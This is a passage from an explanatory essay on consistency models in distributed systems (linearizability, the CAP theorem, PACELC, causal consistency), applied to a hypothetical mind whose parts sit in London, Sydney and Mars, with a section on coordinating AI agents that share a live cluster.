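According to *Implementing Shared Registers in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems* (Ruppert, 2007), a write takes two message delays and a read takes four. Two of the three sites in the example are a majority, so London and Sydney can confirm each other's operations without Mars. A write by London takes 170 milliseconds, or 17 reasoning steps, and a read takes 340 milliseconds, or 34 steps. Mars always needs a reply from Earth, so its reads take 40 minutes, or 240,000 steps, and its writes to any belief it is in charge of take 20 minutes. If two sites were on Mars and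 one on Earth, the Earth site would have the long delays instead.

A site that can't reach a majority may wait forever, but it never returns a wrong value. Every method must give up either linearizability or availability during a partition, by the CAP theorem.

### The shortest possible wait

A cleverer method could save some of this time, but not all of it. The basic limit comes from Sandberg and Lipton (1988), in *PRAM*, a report that proposed a faster kind of memory whose copies can disagree. Attiya and Welch later made its assumptions precise. If *r* and *w* are the longest times that a read and a write can take, and *d* is the message delay, then even sequential consistency requires

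*r* + *w* ≥ *d*.

The proof uses the two-variable test. Suppose a write followed by a read took less than 85 milliseconds in total. London could then write its claim and read Sydney's before any message arrived from Sydney, so it would read "none", as if Sydney had done nothing. Sydney would also read "none", which produces the forbidden history.

The minimum wait is 85 milliseconds (8.5 reasoning steps) between London and Sydney, and 10 minutes (60,000 steps) between London and Mars. A site can think about other things in the meantime, so the wait delays only the thoughts that depend on the result.

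Attiya and Welch show that this minimum is achievable, even for linearizability, if clocks are perfectly synchronized and the delay is constant. In one of their methods, reads are instant, and a site that writes a value sends it to the others, then waits for the full delay before changing its own replica, so every replica changes at the same moment. To include Mars, London would have to send out the news of the closure and then keep reading "open" from its own replica for 10 minutes. The three sites would never disagree, but only because London kept using a belief it had good reason to reject. London must also have recorded the news somewhere to send it, so what London believes during those 10 minutes is debatable.

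In another of their methods, writes are instant and every read takes 10 minutes. Attiya and Welch report that later work by Mavronicolas and Roth showed the delay can be divided between reads and writes in any proportion.

One site can wait much longer than the other. Under the majority method, a write and a read together take about half a second in London and an hour on Mars. Starting the two sites at different times in the proof shows that their totals must add up to at least 20 minutes. So if London hardly waits, Mars must wait for nearly a full round trip, whatever method the mind uses.

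A shared agenda has a stricter limit. Attiya and Welch prove that if sites take tasks from the front of a common queue, taking a task can require at least the full message delay, even under sequential consistency, because otherwise two sites could take the same task. Adding a task can be instant. A mind that shared one agenda between London and Mars could therefore form intentions immediately, but might need 60,000 steps to find out which site should carry out each one.

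None of these limits makes linearizability slower than sequential consistency, but imperfect clocks and varying message delays together do. If messages take between *d* − *u* and *d*, Attiya and Welch prove that, in the worst case, a linearizable read takes at least *u*/4 and a linearizable write at least *u*/2. Under sequential consistency, either reads or writes can still be instant, while the other kind takes up to 2*d*.

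These results need at least three sites. If a group of sites on Earth had links like the one between London and Sydney, and congestion sometimes added 20 milliseconds, the minimum would be 5 milliseconds for a read and 10 for a write, or half a step and one step. Between planets, a variation of two minutes would raise these minimums to 3,000 and 6,000 steps. But the example fixes the delay to Mars, so *u* is zero, the extra wait disappears, and giving up real-time order would not reduce the minimum wait.

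### Groups of operations

Two sites can double-book even a linearizable slot if they check it and write to it in separate steps. London reads the slot and finds it free, and then Sydney does the same. London writes "London's convoy", and Sydney overwrites it with "Sydney's convoy". Every read returned the latest value, so the history is linearizable, but both sites now treat the slot as theirs.

Each site's read and write belong together, and databases let a program group such operations into a transaction. A history is serializable if its results match those of some history in which each transaction finishes before the next begins. This rules out the double booking, because whichever transaction came second would have found the slot taken.

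Serializability allows the sequence to differ from the real-time order of transactions. A history is strictly serializable if the sequence also places one transaction before another whenever the first ended before the second began. Linearizability is the special case in which each transaction is a single operation on a single item. But neither serializability nor strict serializability can be checked item by item. The blog post *serializability linearizability and locality* notes that Herlihy and Wing mention this about strict serializability almost in passing.

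Grouping operations also creates a new kind of delay. Once both sites have read "free", they cannot both finish, so the system must cancel one transaction and restart it. Under linearizability, an operation that is defined for every possible value of the item never has to wait for another unfinished operation, though it may still have to wait for messages. For a mind, restarting a transaction could mean throwing away a whole train of thought.

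### Serializable teams of agents

This is already a practical problem for teams of AI agents. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same live cluster of computers. Agent A must find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B must set up a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service currently runs.

A lists the services before the trial copy exists. B reads the faulty version before A repairs it, then builds the copy from that version. A then repairs the three services on its list, and both agents report success. The faulty trial copy remains, ready to receive live traffic. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the copy and repaired it. As with the rival claims on the bridge, each agent missed what the other wrote, so no single order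 explains the result.

Databases usually prevent this in one of two ways. With two-phase locking, a transaction locks everything it reads or writes and holds the locks until it finishes. This works well when transactions take milliseconds, but an agent may think for minutes or hours. Agents also read widely before they act, so they lock many things they never change. Two agents can easily block each other by each waiting for the other's locks, and the system then has to cancel one of their transactions.

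Optimistic concurrency control lets transactions run without locks and keeps their writes in a private buffer. At the end, it checks whether anything they read has changed, and if so, discards the work and starts again. For an agent, an irrelevant change to one file it read could waste an hour of reasoning. Many of an agent's actions also can't be buffered. For example, a change to a live cluster takes effect immediately. Locking has a similar weakness, since cancelling an agent means undoing actions that have already happened.

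CoAgent relies on the agents' ability to judge whether a change matters. It fixes the agents' order before they start, and each read returns the value that is right for the agent's place in that order, as far as the system knows at the time. Writes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether its plan depends on the old value and repairs only the affected parts. If writes arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes them with a reversal procedure that comes with each tool, then reapplies them in the right order.

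Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. If they went both ways, the agents might never finish. For example, if one agent had to set *x* to half of *y* and another had to set *y* to half of *x*, each correction would trigger another.

Lyu and colleagues tested the system on ten pairs of tasks that they had chosen to conflict, with ten trials of each pair. They also timed each method on the trial-copy case:

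| Method | Average speed compared with one agent at a time | Time on the trial-copy case | Result in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 s | correct |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s | wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | correct |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s | correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | correct |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic control cancelled work 0.95 times per trial. It used 1.83 times as much language-model input and output as running one agent at a time, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as much. In the trial-copy case, agent B took 6.4 seconds to learn of the repair and correct the copy, while optimistic control spent about 29 seconds redoing the work.

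The guarantee depends on the agents' judgment. In five of the 100 CoAgent trials, an agent misjudged how a notification affected its task. The proof assumes that this never happens, and that agents act on shared items only through tools that declare what they read and write. The proof also covers only the state after every agent has finished and dealt with its notifications. Until then, outsiders may see combinations that no serial order would produce, such as the faulty trial copy in the seconds before B corrected it.

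A mind could use the same method to revise plans instead of discarding them, but the experiments had no long delays between sites. All the agents' actions went through one layer of software, which could notify an agent before its next thought. If Mars came after London in the fixed order, it might act on an old belief for 10 minutes before a notification arrived, and then have to re-examine 60,000 steps of reasoning. For actions that no one can undo, such as payments, CoAgent makes an agent wait until all the earlier agents have finished. Mars would have to wait for London to finish its task, and then another 10 minutes for the notification to arrive.

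## What the CAP theorem and PACELC force on a spread-out mind

In all of these waits, messages eventually get through. Suppose instead that the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and blocks every signal for two weeks. On the first day, the London site records that the bridge has closed. On the second day, a haulier asks the Mars site whether the bridge is open. The Mars site can answer from its own replica, which still reads "open", or make the haulier wait until the link returns.

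In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. His conjecture became the CAP theorem, named after those three properties. A partition is a period in which messages between some sites do not arrive.

### What Gilbert and Lynch proved

In 2002 Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved a precise version. They gave each word a narrow meaning:

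- Consistency is linearizability for a single item that sites can read and write.
- Availability means that every request to a working site eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

Their proof compares three runs of the same system. In each run, both replicas start at "open" and the network loses every message between London and Mars.

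1. London writes "closed", and nobody uses the Mars site. London hears nothing from Mars, but availability requires it to finish the write anyway.
2. Nobody writes anything, and someone asks Mars about the bridge. Availability requires an answer. The answer must be "open", since the item has never had another value.
3. London writes "closed", as in the first run. After the write ends, someone asks Mars, as in the second run. Mars has received no messages in either run, so it again answers "open".

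The third history is not linearizable, because the read began after the write had ended but returned the old value. A more intelligent Mars site would do no better, because if it guessed "closed" in the third run, it would also guess "closed" in the second, when the bridge was open.

Giving the sites clocks does not remove the contradiction, because the question can reach Mars at the same clock time in both runs. Clocks do help, though, because without them a site cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch show that without clocks, a system that always responds must give stale answers even in some runs where every message eventually arrives.

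If messages either arrive within a known time or never arrive, a mind can give stale answers only during partitions. In one of Gilbert and Lynch's methods, a single site keeps the official value. If that site is London, Mars sends each question there and uses its own replica only if no reply arrives within the time needed for a round trip plus processing. The haulier would wait about 20 minutes for an answer, which could be stale only if the link had failed. In a further version, London resends each update until every site has confirmed it, which guarantees that old disagreements end once no messages have been lost for a fixed period.

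### "Two out of three"

People often summarize the theorem by saying that a system can have any two of consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Brewer criticized this summary in 2012 because designers cannot choose whether to have partitions, as Lee, Bateni and colleagues recount in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021). The mind's builders cannot stop the Sun from blocking the link. They can only choose what to give up while it does, and CAP requires them to give up nothing at other times. Brewer also described partitions as a matter of degree, since every network has some delay and a complete failure is the extreme case.

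Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, went further and argued that engineers should stop using CAP to justify their designs. One problem is that Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability sets no time limit, so Mars could answer the haulier after two weeks and still count as available.

If every partition eventually ends, sites can satisfy both availability and linearizability by waiting, so the proof of the CAP theorem needs a partition that could last for ever. But in such a partition, Mars would never learn of the closure, and even eventual consistency would be impossible. So the theorem as stated does not establish the conclusion engineers usually draw from it, that availability is compatible with eventual consistency but not with linearizability.

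Kleppmann repairs it by testing each model only on runs in which every message eventually arrives, while still requiring sites to respond even if they never receive a message. Eventual consistency passes this test and linearizability fails. Kleppmann calls this the key result of CAP, but doubts that it is very interesting.

The labels engineers derive from CAP are also misleading. They call a system CP if it keeps consistency during a partition, and AP if it keeps availability. The majority method from the previous section would count as CP. While the Sun blocked the link, London and Sydney would confirm each other's operations as usual, and only Mars would have to stop. If 99% of requests went to the two sites on Earth, 99% would still get a response within 340 milliseconds. Most people would call that highly available, but it is unavailable by Gilbert and Lynch's definition because one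 working site can't respond.

The definition can also be too lenient. It covers only working sites, so a system counts as available even if every site crashes during a partition. Kleppmann prefers to measure availability as the share of requests that succeed within a set time. For a mind, that measure would show how much of it could still act, which the label "CP" does not. *NoSQL Databases* (2020), a survey, reports another complaint, that CAP covers only one kind of fault, in which sites keep working but cannot communicate.

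### When the link works but is slow

In 2012, the database researcher Daniel Abadi proposed extending CAP to PACELC, which also covers normal operation. If there is a partition (P), the system must choose between availability (A) and consistency (C). Else (E), it must choose between low latency (L), meaning a quick response, and consistency (C). *NoSQL Databases* reports that a formal proof followed.

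The second choice affects the example mind more. If the Sun blocked the link for two weeks in every two years, the link would work 98% of the time. CAP would not restrict the mind during that 98%, but every message would still take 10 minutes. Even on Earth, where delays are much shorter, Abadi regards latency as the main reason systems now give up consistency, according to remarks published by the database company ScyllaDB (2024).

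A mind can make the two choices differently. Mars might normally consult its own replica of the convoy timetable, accepting that it may be stale, but refuse to change the timetable while the link is down. The mind would then give up consistency for speed in normal times, but give up availability during a partition to stop the replicas from drifting further apart.

Lee and colleagues combine both choices in one formula. Let *A* be the longest time a site takes to answer, *L* the message delay (including processing time and clock error), and *C* how far out of date an answer may be. If the site has no other reason to wait, then

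*A* = max(*L* − *C*, 0).

For Mars, *L* is 10 minutes. Suppose that London writes "closed" just after noon and someone asks Mars about the bridge at 12:04:

| Staleness allowed | Mars answers at | The answer reflects London's writes up to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12:14 | 12:04 | closed |
| 3 minutes | 12:11 | 12:01 | closed |
| 6 minutes | 12:08 | 11:58 | open |
| 10 minutes | 12:04 | 11:54 | open |

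The first row is Attiya and Welch's method with instant writes and slow reads. In each of the other rows, Mars waits one minute less for every minute of staleness it accepts. If a partition never ends, *L* is infinite, so either *A* or *C* must be infinite too, which makes CAP a special case of the formula. In a two-week partition, the wait and the staleness would have to add up to about two weeks.

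Kleppmann suggests replacing CAP with a simpler test, which is whether an operation's duration depends on the message delay:

| Consistency model | Writes | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | depend on the delay | depend on the delay |
| Sequential consistency | depend on the delay | do not depend on it |
| Causal consistency | do not depend on it | do not depend on it |

Under sequential consistency, either reads or writes can be fast while the other is slow. The table applies when message delays have no upper limit and clocks are not synchronized, so it leaves out Attiya and Welch's methods for perfect clocks and fixed delays, which allow instant linearizable reads. A mind that might lose its link to Mars can't rely on those methods, because they fail if a message takes longer than 10 minutes.

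An operation that has to wait for a message from another site can take as long as the partition lasts. But that site may be nearby. If one site decides every write, a write waits for that site. Under the majority method, an operation waits for the slowest member of the fastest majority, which is why London could carry on without Mars.

### Must a large mind be less unified?

These results suggest an argument that a sufficiently large mind must settle for a weaker kind of unity:

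1. London and Mars both hold the belief about the bridge.
2. London must sometimes change the belief, and Mars must sometimes act on it, before a signal could pass between them.
3. An outsider could detect the resulting disagreement.
4. Therefore the belief is not linearizable, and the mind is less unified about the bridge than a mind in one place would be.

The second premise has to cover both sites. If only Mars had to respond quickly, London could keep the belief linearizable by delaying its own writes, as long as the link worked.

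The third premise shows that the failure of linearizability matters. If nobody outside the mind could detect the failure, sequential consistency might be enough, though it has the same minimum wait. The failure itself depends only on when the operations happened, so it can be shown without the third premise.

Outsiders can easily discover some disagreements between sites. For example, if two sites sell the same slot on the bridge to different hauliers, the hauliers will notice.

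#### Waiting, or thinking more slowly

The mind could avoid the second premise by waiting, or it could slow down. If each reasoning step took 10 minutes instead of 10 milliseconds, London's messages would reach Mars within a single step, and the delay would hardly interrupt the mind's thinking.

But a haulier who needs an answer within five minutes would still not get an up-to-date one. Slowing the mind means it has fewer thoughts during the delay, but the delay lasts just as long for everyone else. So this reply works only when the mind can set its own deadlines, as it can for its plans for next year.

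#### One owner for each item

The mind could reject the first premise by giving each item a single owner and keeping no replicas, so no two copies could disagree. The part on Mars might own beliefs about Martian weather, and the part in London might own beliefs about English roads.

A site that needed an item stored at another site would have to request it. Mars would wait 20 minutes for each answer from London and get none during a partition. For this reason, Lee and colleagues hold that a system needs some replication to stay available when the network fails.

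Even a successful request gives Mars old information. Suppose Mars asks about the bridge at noon, London replies "open" at 12:10, and the bridge closes at 12:11. Mars receives the reply at 12:20 and sends a convoy, which finds the bridge closed. The read is still linearizable, because it took effect at 12:10, after Mars sent the request and before the reply arrived.

London could prevent this kind of mistake only by promising not to change the item until Mars had acted. It can promise that for permission to use the bridge, which it controls, but not for whether the bridge stays open.

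#### Making partitions rare

Better networks can prevent many partitions. *Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet* (Borrill, 2026) proposes hardware in which neighbouring machines confirm every exchange and quickly route around broken links. It aims to repair most faults before any program detects them.

Alternative routes make a network much less likely to split. If each link independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a chain of 10 machines splits with a probability of about 9 in a million. For nine machines in a three-by-three grid, the probability is about 4 in a trillion. This is a good reason to lay more cables between London and Sydney. Extra routes to Mars would help less, because their failures are not independent. Sydney could relay London's messages around a broken transmitter, but the Sun would block both sites' signals at once.

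More importantly, the second premise is about delay, and even a link that never failed would still have a 10-minute delay. Borrill accepts that the time light takes to travel there and back limits how fast two machines can complete an exchange, and that when no route remains, the system still has to choose between consistency and availability.

#### Few decisions are urgent

Most of a mind's decisions can probably wait an hour. The argument that a spread-out mind must be less unified succeeds only when distant sites share an item, one site must change it, and another must use it before a signal can travel between them. It does not follow that the mind must be less unified about everything else, or about the same item when the sites can wait for a signal.

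### Writes that need both sites

Borrill (2026) raises a more radical objection in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*. In Gilbert and Lynch's proof, London can write "closed" by itself. Borrill proposes that every write be a transaction between two sites, which either completes for both or does not happen. During a partition, London and Mars could not complete the transaction, so both would keep the old value and still agree. Each could continue with transactions that did not involve the other. Borrill concludes that the trade-off disappears. The theorem would still be valid, but only for systems in which sites send one-way messages.

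Whether this works depends on what happens to London's request to write "closed". *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part V* (Borrill, 2026), published a week later, describes such a transaction as tentative until the partition ends or the system finds another route. London's request may therefore wait for ever, which is what Gilbert and Lynch mean by unavailability. London could instead reject the request immediately, but a refusal should not count as a response, because a system that refused every request would then be perfectly available.

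CAP applies only to items that sites on both sides of the partition need to use, so each site can keep working on its own items. Gilbert and Lynch had already described the consistent option, a system that stops responding to some requests when messages are lost. Borrill proposes the same option under a different name.

The October 2026 version of the paper on Open Æthernet makes a more modest claim. Borrill writes that CAP remains correct during a complete break in the network, and claims only to reduce the number of smaller faults that programs mistake for a complete break.

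Two-party writes would be an odd way for a mind to form beliefs. As with Attiya and Welch's delayed writes, London would have to keep believing the bridge was open after watching it close, for at least 20 minutes with a working link and up to two weeks without one. London could keep the news as a tentative note and use it to turn lorries away, but it would then be acting on information that Mars did not have, and the two sites would behave differently even though their official replicas matched.

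Sites on different planets also probably can't guarantee that a transaction will always complete at both or neither. Suppose Mars accepts London's write and sends a confirmation, but the link fails before the confirmation arrives. Mars has the new value, but London can't tell. More confirmations don't solve the problem, because the last one can always get lost. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals problem, after two generals who must agree on a time to attack but can't be sure that their messengers will get through.

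Borrill replies that there are no messages in flight, only exchanges that completed or did not. On this view, we don't need to assume that a message can have left one machine and not yet reached another, and no experiment could detect one in that state. This is hard to accept for a signal that spends 10 minutes between planets, since a relay halfway could record it. The October version of Borrill's other paper is more careful. It explicitly assumes that both ends always reach the same outcome, even if a fault affects only one direction, and leaves the proof to other work.

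Refusing to act alone is still sensible for some items. If London and Mars both want the last slot on the bridge, it is better for neither to get it during a partition than for both to send a convoy.

### A choice for each item

Delay therefore does not force a weak consistency model on the whole mind. It forces a choice between waiting and risking disagreement, which the mind can make separately for each item and change from one moment to the next. Van Roy (2019), in *Reflections on scalability and consistency*, makes the same point about computer systems, describing a large one as "a rainbow of interacting instances of CAP". The example mind might choose as follows:

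| Item | Arrangement | While the link works | During the two-week partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather on Mars | Mars has the only copy | Mars reads it at once; London waits 20 minutes | London cannot read it |
| Whether the bridge is open | every site has a replica and reads it without asking | Mars may be 10 minutes out of date | Mars may be two weeks out of date |
| The last slot on the bridge | London decides every claim | London can claim it at once; Mars waits 20 minutes | Mars cannot claim it |

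The best choice for an item can change as its value changes. Van Roy observes that a system needs more information to make a yes-or-no decision when the facts are near the boundary between yes and no. Local information is enough when they are far from it. Suppose the mind may send no more than 1,000 lorries over the bridge in a day. If Mars knows that the total was 100 ten minutes ago, and that the other sites can't have sent 900 since then, it can send one more without asking. At 999, it has to wait for the others or risk breaking the limit.

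The choice can also depend on which sites are involved. Kleppmann describes databases that are linearizable within each data centre but only causally consistent between data centres, so that users never wait for a distant one. London and Sydney could similarly share a linearizable set of beliefs while Mars kept replicas under a weaker model. The parts of the mind in London and Sydney would then be as unified as a single memory, but less unified with the part on Mars.

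## Eventual and causal consistency: what sites can keep without waiting

Mars can carry on through a two-week partition only by reading and writing its own replicas, and it won't learn what London has done in the meantime. But the mind can still choose how orderly Mars's beliefs will be, both during the partition and when the delayed messages arrive. Eventual consistency requires very little order, while causal consistency requires much more without making any site wait.

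### What eventual consistency promises

In *Don't Settle for Eventual Consistency*, Lloyd, Freedman and colleagues (2014) define eventual consistency as a guarantee that every write at one site eventually appears at the others, and that sites which have received the same writes hold the same values. Many definitions guarantee agreement only if writing stops, which would be of little use to a mind that never stops learning.

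Neither promise has a deadline. Almeida (2024) points out in *A Framework for Consistency Models in Distributed Systems* that the promise that writes will eventually appear can fail only in an infinite history. If Mars still hadn't heard about the bridge after a century, the mind would not yet have broken that promise. The other can fail in a finite history, for example if Sydney and Mars have received the same writes but give different answers.

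Eventual consistency also doesn't guarantee that sites see writes in order. In an example from Lloyd and colleagues, someone on the West Coast of the United States sets A, then B, then C. A reader on the East Coast may see only B, and a reader in Europe only C. Suppose London writes the steps of an argument: the bridge is closed, the tunnel is free, so the convoy should use the tunnel. Sydney might have only the middle step and Mars only the conclusion.

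Even when the sites finally agree, they may agree on a poor value. Suppose Alice accepts two friend requests at once through different data centres, and each centre adds one to her friend count. If the system keeps only the last write, her total rises by one instead of two. A mind could lose half of what it learned in the same way, unless it had a better method of combining concurrent writes.

### Four guarantees for a train of thought

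A session is a series of reads and writes by one user or program, which may use several sites along the way. In a mind, it could be a train of thought that starts in London and continues in Sydney. Database researchers have defined four guarantees for sessions, and eventual consistency provides none of them:

| Guarantee | What it requires | A failure in the example mind |
|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | A session never reads a value older than one it has written | A thought decides in London to use the tunnel, moves to Sydney, and finds no sign of the decision |
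| Monotonic reads | A session that has read a value never goes back to an older one | A thought learns in London that the bridge has closed, then believes in Sydney that it is open |
| Monotonic writes | Every site applies a session's writes in the order the session made them | A thought sets a departure for 3 o'clock and then changes it to 4, but Mars applies the changes in reverse and keeps 3 |
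| Writes follow reads | A site that shows a write also shows what the session had read before making it | A thought reads that the bridge has closed and orders a detour, but Mars sees the detour and still believes the bridge is open |

The first two failures confuse the train of thought itself, while the other two can confuse any part of the mind that later relies on it.

A thought that stays in London can always read its own decisions, because it reads from the same replica it writes to. If it moves to another site, such as Sydney, it could carry a record of everything it has read and written, and wait to continue until that site has all of it. But Almeida notes that such a check may cause delay and does not work during a partition.

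### Causal consistency

Under causal consistency, a site shows a write only after it has shown everything that happened before it. Lloyd and colleagues define "happened before" using Lamport's relation, with reads in place of messages, so a write comes before any read that returns its value.

In their example, Alice posts that she has lost her wedding ring, then comments that she has found it upstairs. Bob reads both and replies that he is glad. Under eventual consistency, a distant data centre may show the original post and Bob's reply without the comment in between, so Bob seems pleased that the ring is missing.

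Causal consistency forbids any site from showing Bob's reply without Alice's comment, because Bob read the comment before he replied.

Lloyd and colleagues built two storage systems that enforce this order. Each write carries a list of the writes it depends on, and a distant data centre applies it only after applying those. The list can be short, because Bob's reply only has to list Alice's comment, which in turn lists her post. The data centre where Bob writes accepts his reply without waiting, and the distant one can keep serving reads from the writes it has already applied.

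The same mistake could be serious in a mind. Suppose London writes that a driver is missing, and later that the driver is safe. Sydney reads both messages and writes that no search is needed. If Mars received Sydney's message after London's first but before London's second, the mind would seem to Mars to have decided to abandon a missing driver. Under causal consistency, Mars holds back Sydney's message until it has received the report that the driver is safe.

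In the meantime, Mars has received the decision but does not yet act on it. Almeida therefore separates the order of messages from the order in which their contents become visible. In a mind, this means a site may have received a message without yet believing it.

Happened-before covers every possible influence, so the delay can be longer than necessary. If Sydney had read a thousand other items that morning, its decision about the driver would count as depending on all of them, and Mars could be unable to see the decision until a late weather report arrived.

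#### Two concurrent changes of mind

*The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives an example of concurrent writes, adapted here to a departure time stored in both London and Sydney. London sets the time to 1 o'clock and then to 2. Sydney reads "1 o'clock" before the second change arrives, and sets the time to 3. Causal consistency requires every site to apply the change to 1 o'clock first, but the changes to 2 and 3 are concurrent, so sites may apply them in either order. If London applies Sydney's change last and Sydney applies London's last, London ends with 3 and Sydney with 2, and causal consistency allows them to disagree for ever.

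*Extending Causal Consistency to any Object Defined by a Sequential Specification* (2018) calls an object single-view under a strong model, such as sequential consistency, and multi-view under causal consistency, where each process has its own view. These views can differ only if some writes are concurrent. Perrin, Mostefaoui and Jard (2016), in *Causal Consistency*, prove that a causally consistent history is also sequentially consistent if, for any two writes, one happened before the other.

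So if the sites took turns changing their beliefs, and each took in all earlier changes first, the mind would behave like a single memory to all its parts. The sites could still read instantly, but they would have to wait their turn to write. Letting only one site change each belief would not be enough, because the rival claims on the bridge slot had one writer each and each site still missed the other's claim.

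Causal consistency cannot enforce a shared limit either. Lloyd and colleagues describe a couple who have $1,000 in a joint account and each withdraw $1,000 at the same time through different data centres. Both withdrawals succeed because neither data centre has received a record of the other withdrawal, and the balance ends at −$1,000.

### The limit for sites that never wait

In 2011, Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin, in *Consistency, Availability, and Convergence*, proved how strong a consistency model can be if sites never wait. Their result uses three definitions:

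- A system is always available if every read and write can finish, whichever messages the network loses.
- A system is one-way convergent if any two sites can come to agree through one transfer in each direction. If London stops writing and receives nothing, it must eventually send enough for Mars to catch up. Mars can then send enough back for both to read the same values, provided neither writes anything new.
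- Real-time causal consistency is causal consistency with one more condition. If one operation ended before another began, the system may not treat the later one as having come first.

Suppose London writes "closed" at noon, but its message to Sydney is delayed. At 12:05 Sydney writes "one lane open" from a newer report, and then London's message arrives. If London's writes always override Sydney's, Sydney will now read only "closed", and an older belief will have replaced a newer one. Causal consistency allows this because neither site had received the other's write before making its own, but the extra condition in real-time causal consistency forbids it.

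Mahajan and colleagues prove that a system that is always available and one-way convergent can provide real-time causal consistency, but no stronger model.

#### Why nothing stronger is possible

In their model, a read of an item returns every preceding write to it that no later write has replaced. If several concurrent writes remain, the read returns them all, and a separate program can choose among them.

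Suppose that some system meets a stronger model without giving up availability or convergence. The stronger model must reject at least one history that real-time causal consistency allows. The proof makes the system produce that history:

1. Run the operations of the rejected history in an order that fits its happened-before graph. Each one finishes, because the system is always available.
2. Wherever a write at one site comes before an operation at another, wait until the first site has sent enough to bring the second up to date. Convergence guarantees that it will. Deliver those messages just before the operation, and no others.
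3. Check what each read returns. It cannot return a write that did not come before it in the graph, since no message brought the news. It must return any write that did, unless the system treats another write as a replacement.
4. Suppose the system drops London's write because it treats a concurrent write by Sydney as the replacement. Run everything again with the same messages, but let London write only after Sydney has finished. The sites cannot see real time, so the system drops London's write again. It has now put a later write before an earlier one, which real-time causal consistency forbids, and so does anything stronger.

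Every read therefore returns what it returned in the rejected history, so the system does not meet the stronger model after all.

The last step depends on sites having no access to real time, and the model lets their clocks run at different speeds. Strictly, the theorem does not cover a mind with nearly synchronized clocks, like the one in the example. But such clocks would still not give the Mars site any information about what the London site had written.

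#### A design that reaches the limit

Each site keeps a log of writes and labels every write with a vector clock. It also keeps the latest writes to each item, so it can answer a read immediately. From time to time, it sends its log to all the other sites. When a site receives new writes, it adds them to its own log and discards any older values that they causally follow.

Let the vectors count only writes, in the order London, Sydney, Mars. London writes "closed" with [1, 0, 0], and Sydney concurrently writes "one lane open" with [0, 1, 0]. Mars receives both reports and keeps them, since each vector is larger than the other in one entry. It concludes that lorries should stay away and writes "closed to lorries" with [1, 1, 1]. When this report reaches Earth, it replaces both earlier ones, because its vector is at least as large as theirs in every entry.

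Until then, anyone who asks the Mars site gets two answers. Together they accurately reflect what the mind knows, but a driver who has to choose a road needs a way to pick one answer.

#### Why the sites have to talk

If convergence were not required, the limit would be easy to beat. Sites could stop communicating, and each could read only its own latest write. They would never wait, and the system would be stronger than causal consistency, meaning only that it would allow fewer histories. Mahajan and colleagues also mention a system whose sites communicate only when the number of their last write is divisible by 100. This too is technically stronger than causal consistency, but no more useful.

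A description of how unified a mind is needs to include whether its sites take in one another's writes, as well as which histories it allows. Three minds that never exchanged a message could satisfy a very strict rule about what each may read, but nobody would call them one mind. The CAP theorem needs no separate condition for this because linearizability already requires a later read at one site to reflect an earlier write at another.

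Models stronger than real-time causal consistency would be possible under a weaker form of convergence, in which sites only had to agree after communicating in both directions at once. The sites could then settle on an order for concurrent writes during the exchange. Mahajan and colleagues found only artificial examples of such models.

#### A site that tells two stories

So far every site has reported its writes accurately. Suppose instead that Sydney reports its first write to London as "bridge closed" and to Mars as "tunnel closed". If the mind requires each site's writes to form one sequence, London and Mars can never accept each other's updates, because each would have to accept a second, conflicting first write from Sydney. Mahajan and colleagues prove that an available and convergent system cannot keep this rule if sites may send false reports.

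The remedy is to treat Sydney's conflicting stories as concurrent writes by two imaginary sites, which lets London and Mars keep sharing updates. With *n* honest sites and *k* dishonest ones, there can be up to *n* × 2^(*k*−1) separate stories, which is two in this case.

### Is causal consistency the strongest available level?

Real-time causal consistency is stronger than causal consistency and just as available, and Mahajan and colleagues report that most systems advertised as causal seem to provide it. So it isn't quite right to summarize these results, as people often do, by saying that causal consistency is the strongest model an available system can provide.

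The limit also changes with the kind of item and the assumptions about the system. In *Limitations of highly-available eventually-consistent data stores*, Attiya, Ellen and Morrison (2015) studied items that keep several concurrent values, as Mars does with the two reports about the bridge. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an eventually consistent store cannot satisfy any model stronger than observable causal consistency. Viotti and Vukolić explain that this model requires the system to show that two writes were concurrent whenever the sites could infer it from what they have read. For example, if Mars can infer that London and Sydney each wrote without knowing about the other's report, it must see both reports.

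Unlike the limit for real-time causal consistency, this one may not be achievable. In *Monotonic Prefix Consistency in Distributed Systems*, Girault, Gössler and colleagues (2017) described it as an open question whether any system could provide observable causal consistency. Attiya, Ellen and Morrison also showed that a store that is both causally and eventually consistent must sometimes send very large messages, with no upper limit on their size even when the number of sites and items is fixed.

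#### Available models that causal consistency does not include

Even if nothing stronger than a given model is possible, another possible model may be neither stronger nor weaker than it. Under monotonic prefix consistency, the model that Girault and colleagues study, all sites apply writes in the same order, though some may be further behind. If London has applied five changes, Mars may have applied the first three of them, but never a different three. Neither this model nor causal consistency is stronger than the other. Monotonic prefix consistency forbids the lasting disagreement about the departure time that causal consistency allows, but it lets the agreed order put an effect before its cause, which causal consistency forbids.

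A simple way to provide it is to let London choose the order of writes. Mars sends its writes to London and applies them when they come back, while it answers questions from its own replica. Girault and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee is possible for observers who know the order of their own reads but not when or where a write happened. Such observers could not tell the mind from one with a single memory. Mars could, because its own decisions would take 20 minutes to appear in its replica.

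Even the word "causal" covers several models. Suppose each site keeps a list of its last two reports about the bridge. London writes "closed" while Sydney writes "one lane open", and each reads its list before and after hearing from the other:

| Model | London, before | London, after | Sydney, before | Sydney, after |
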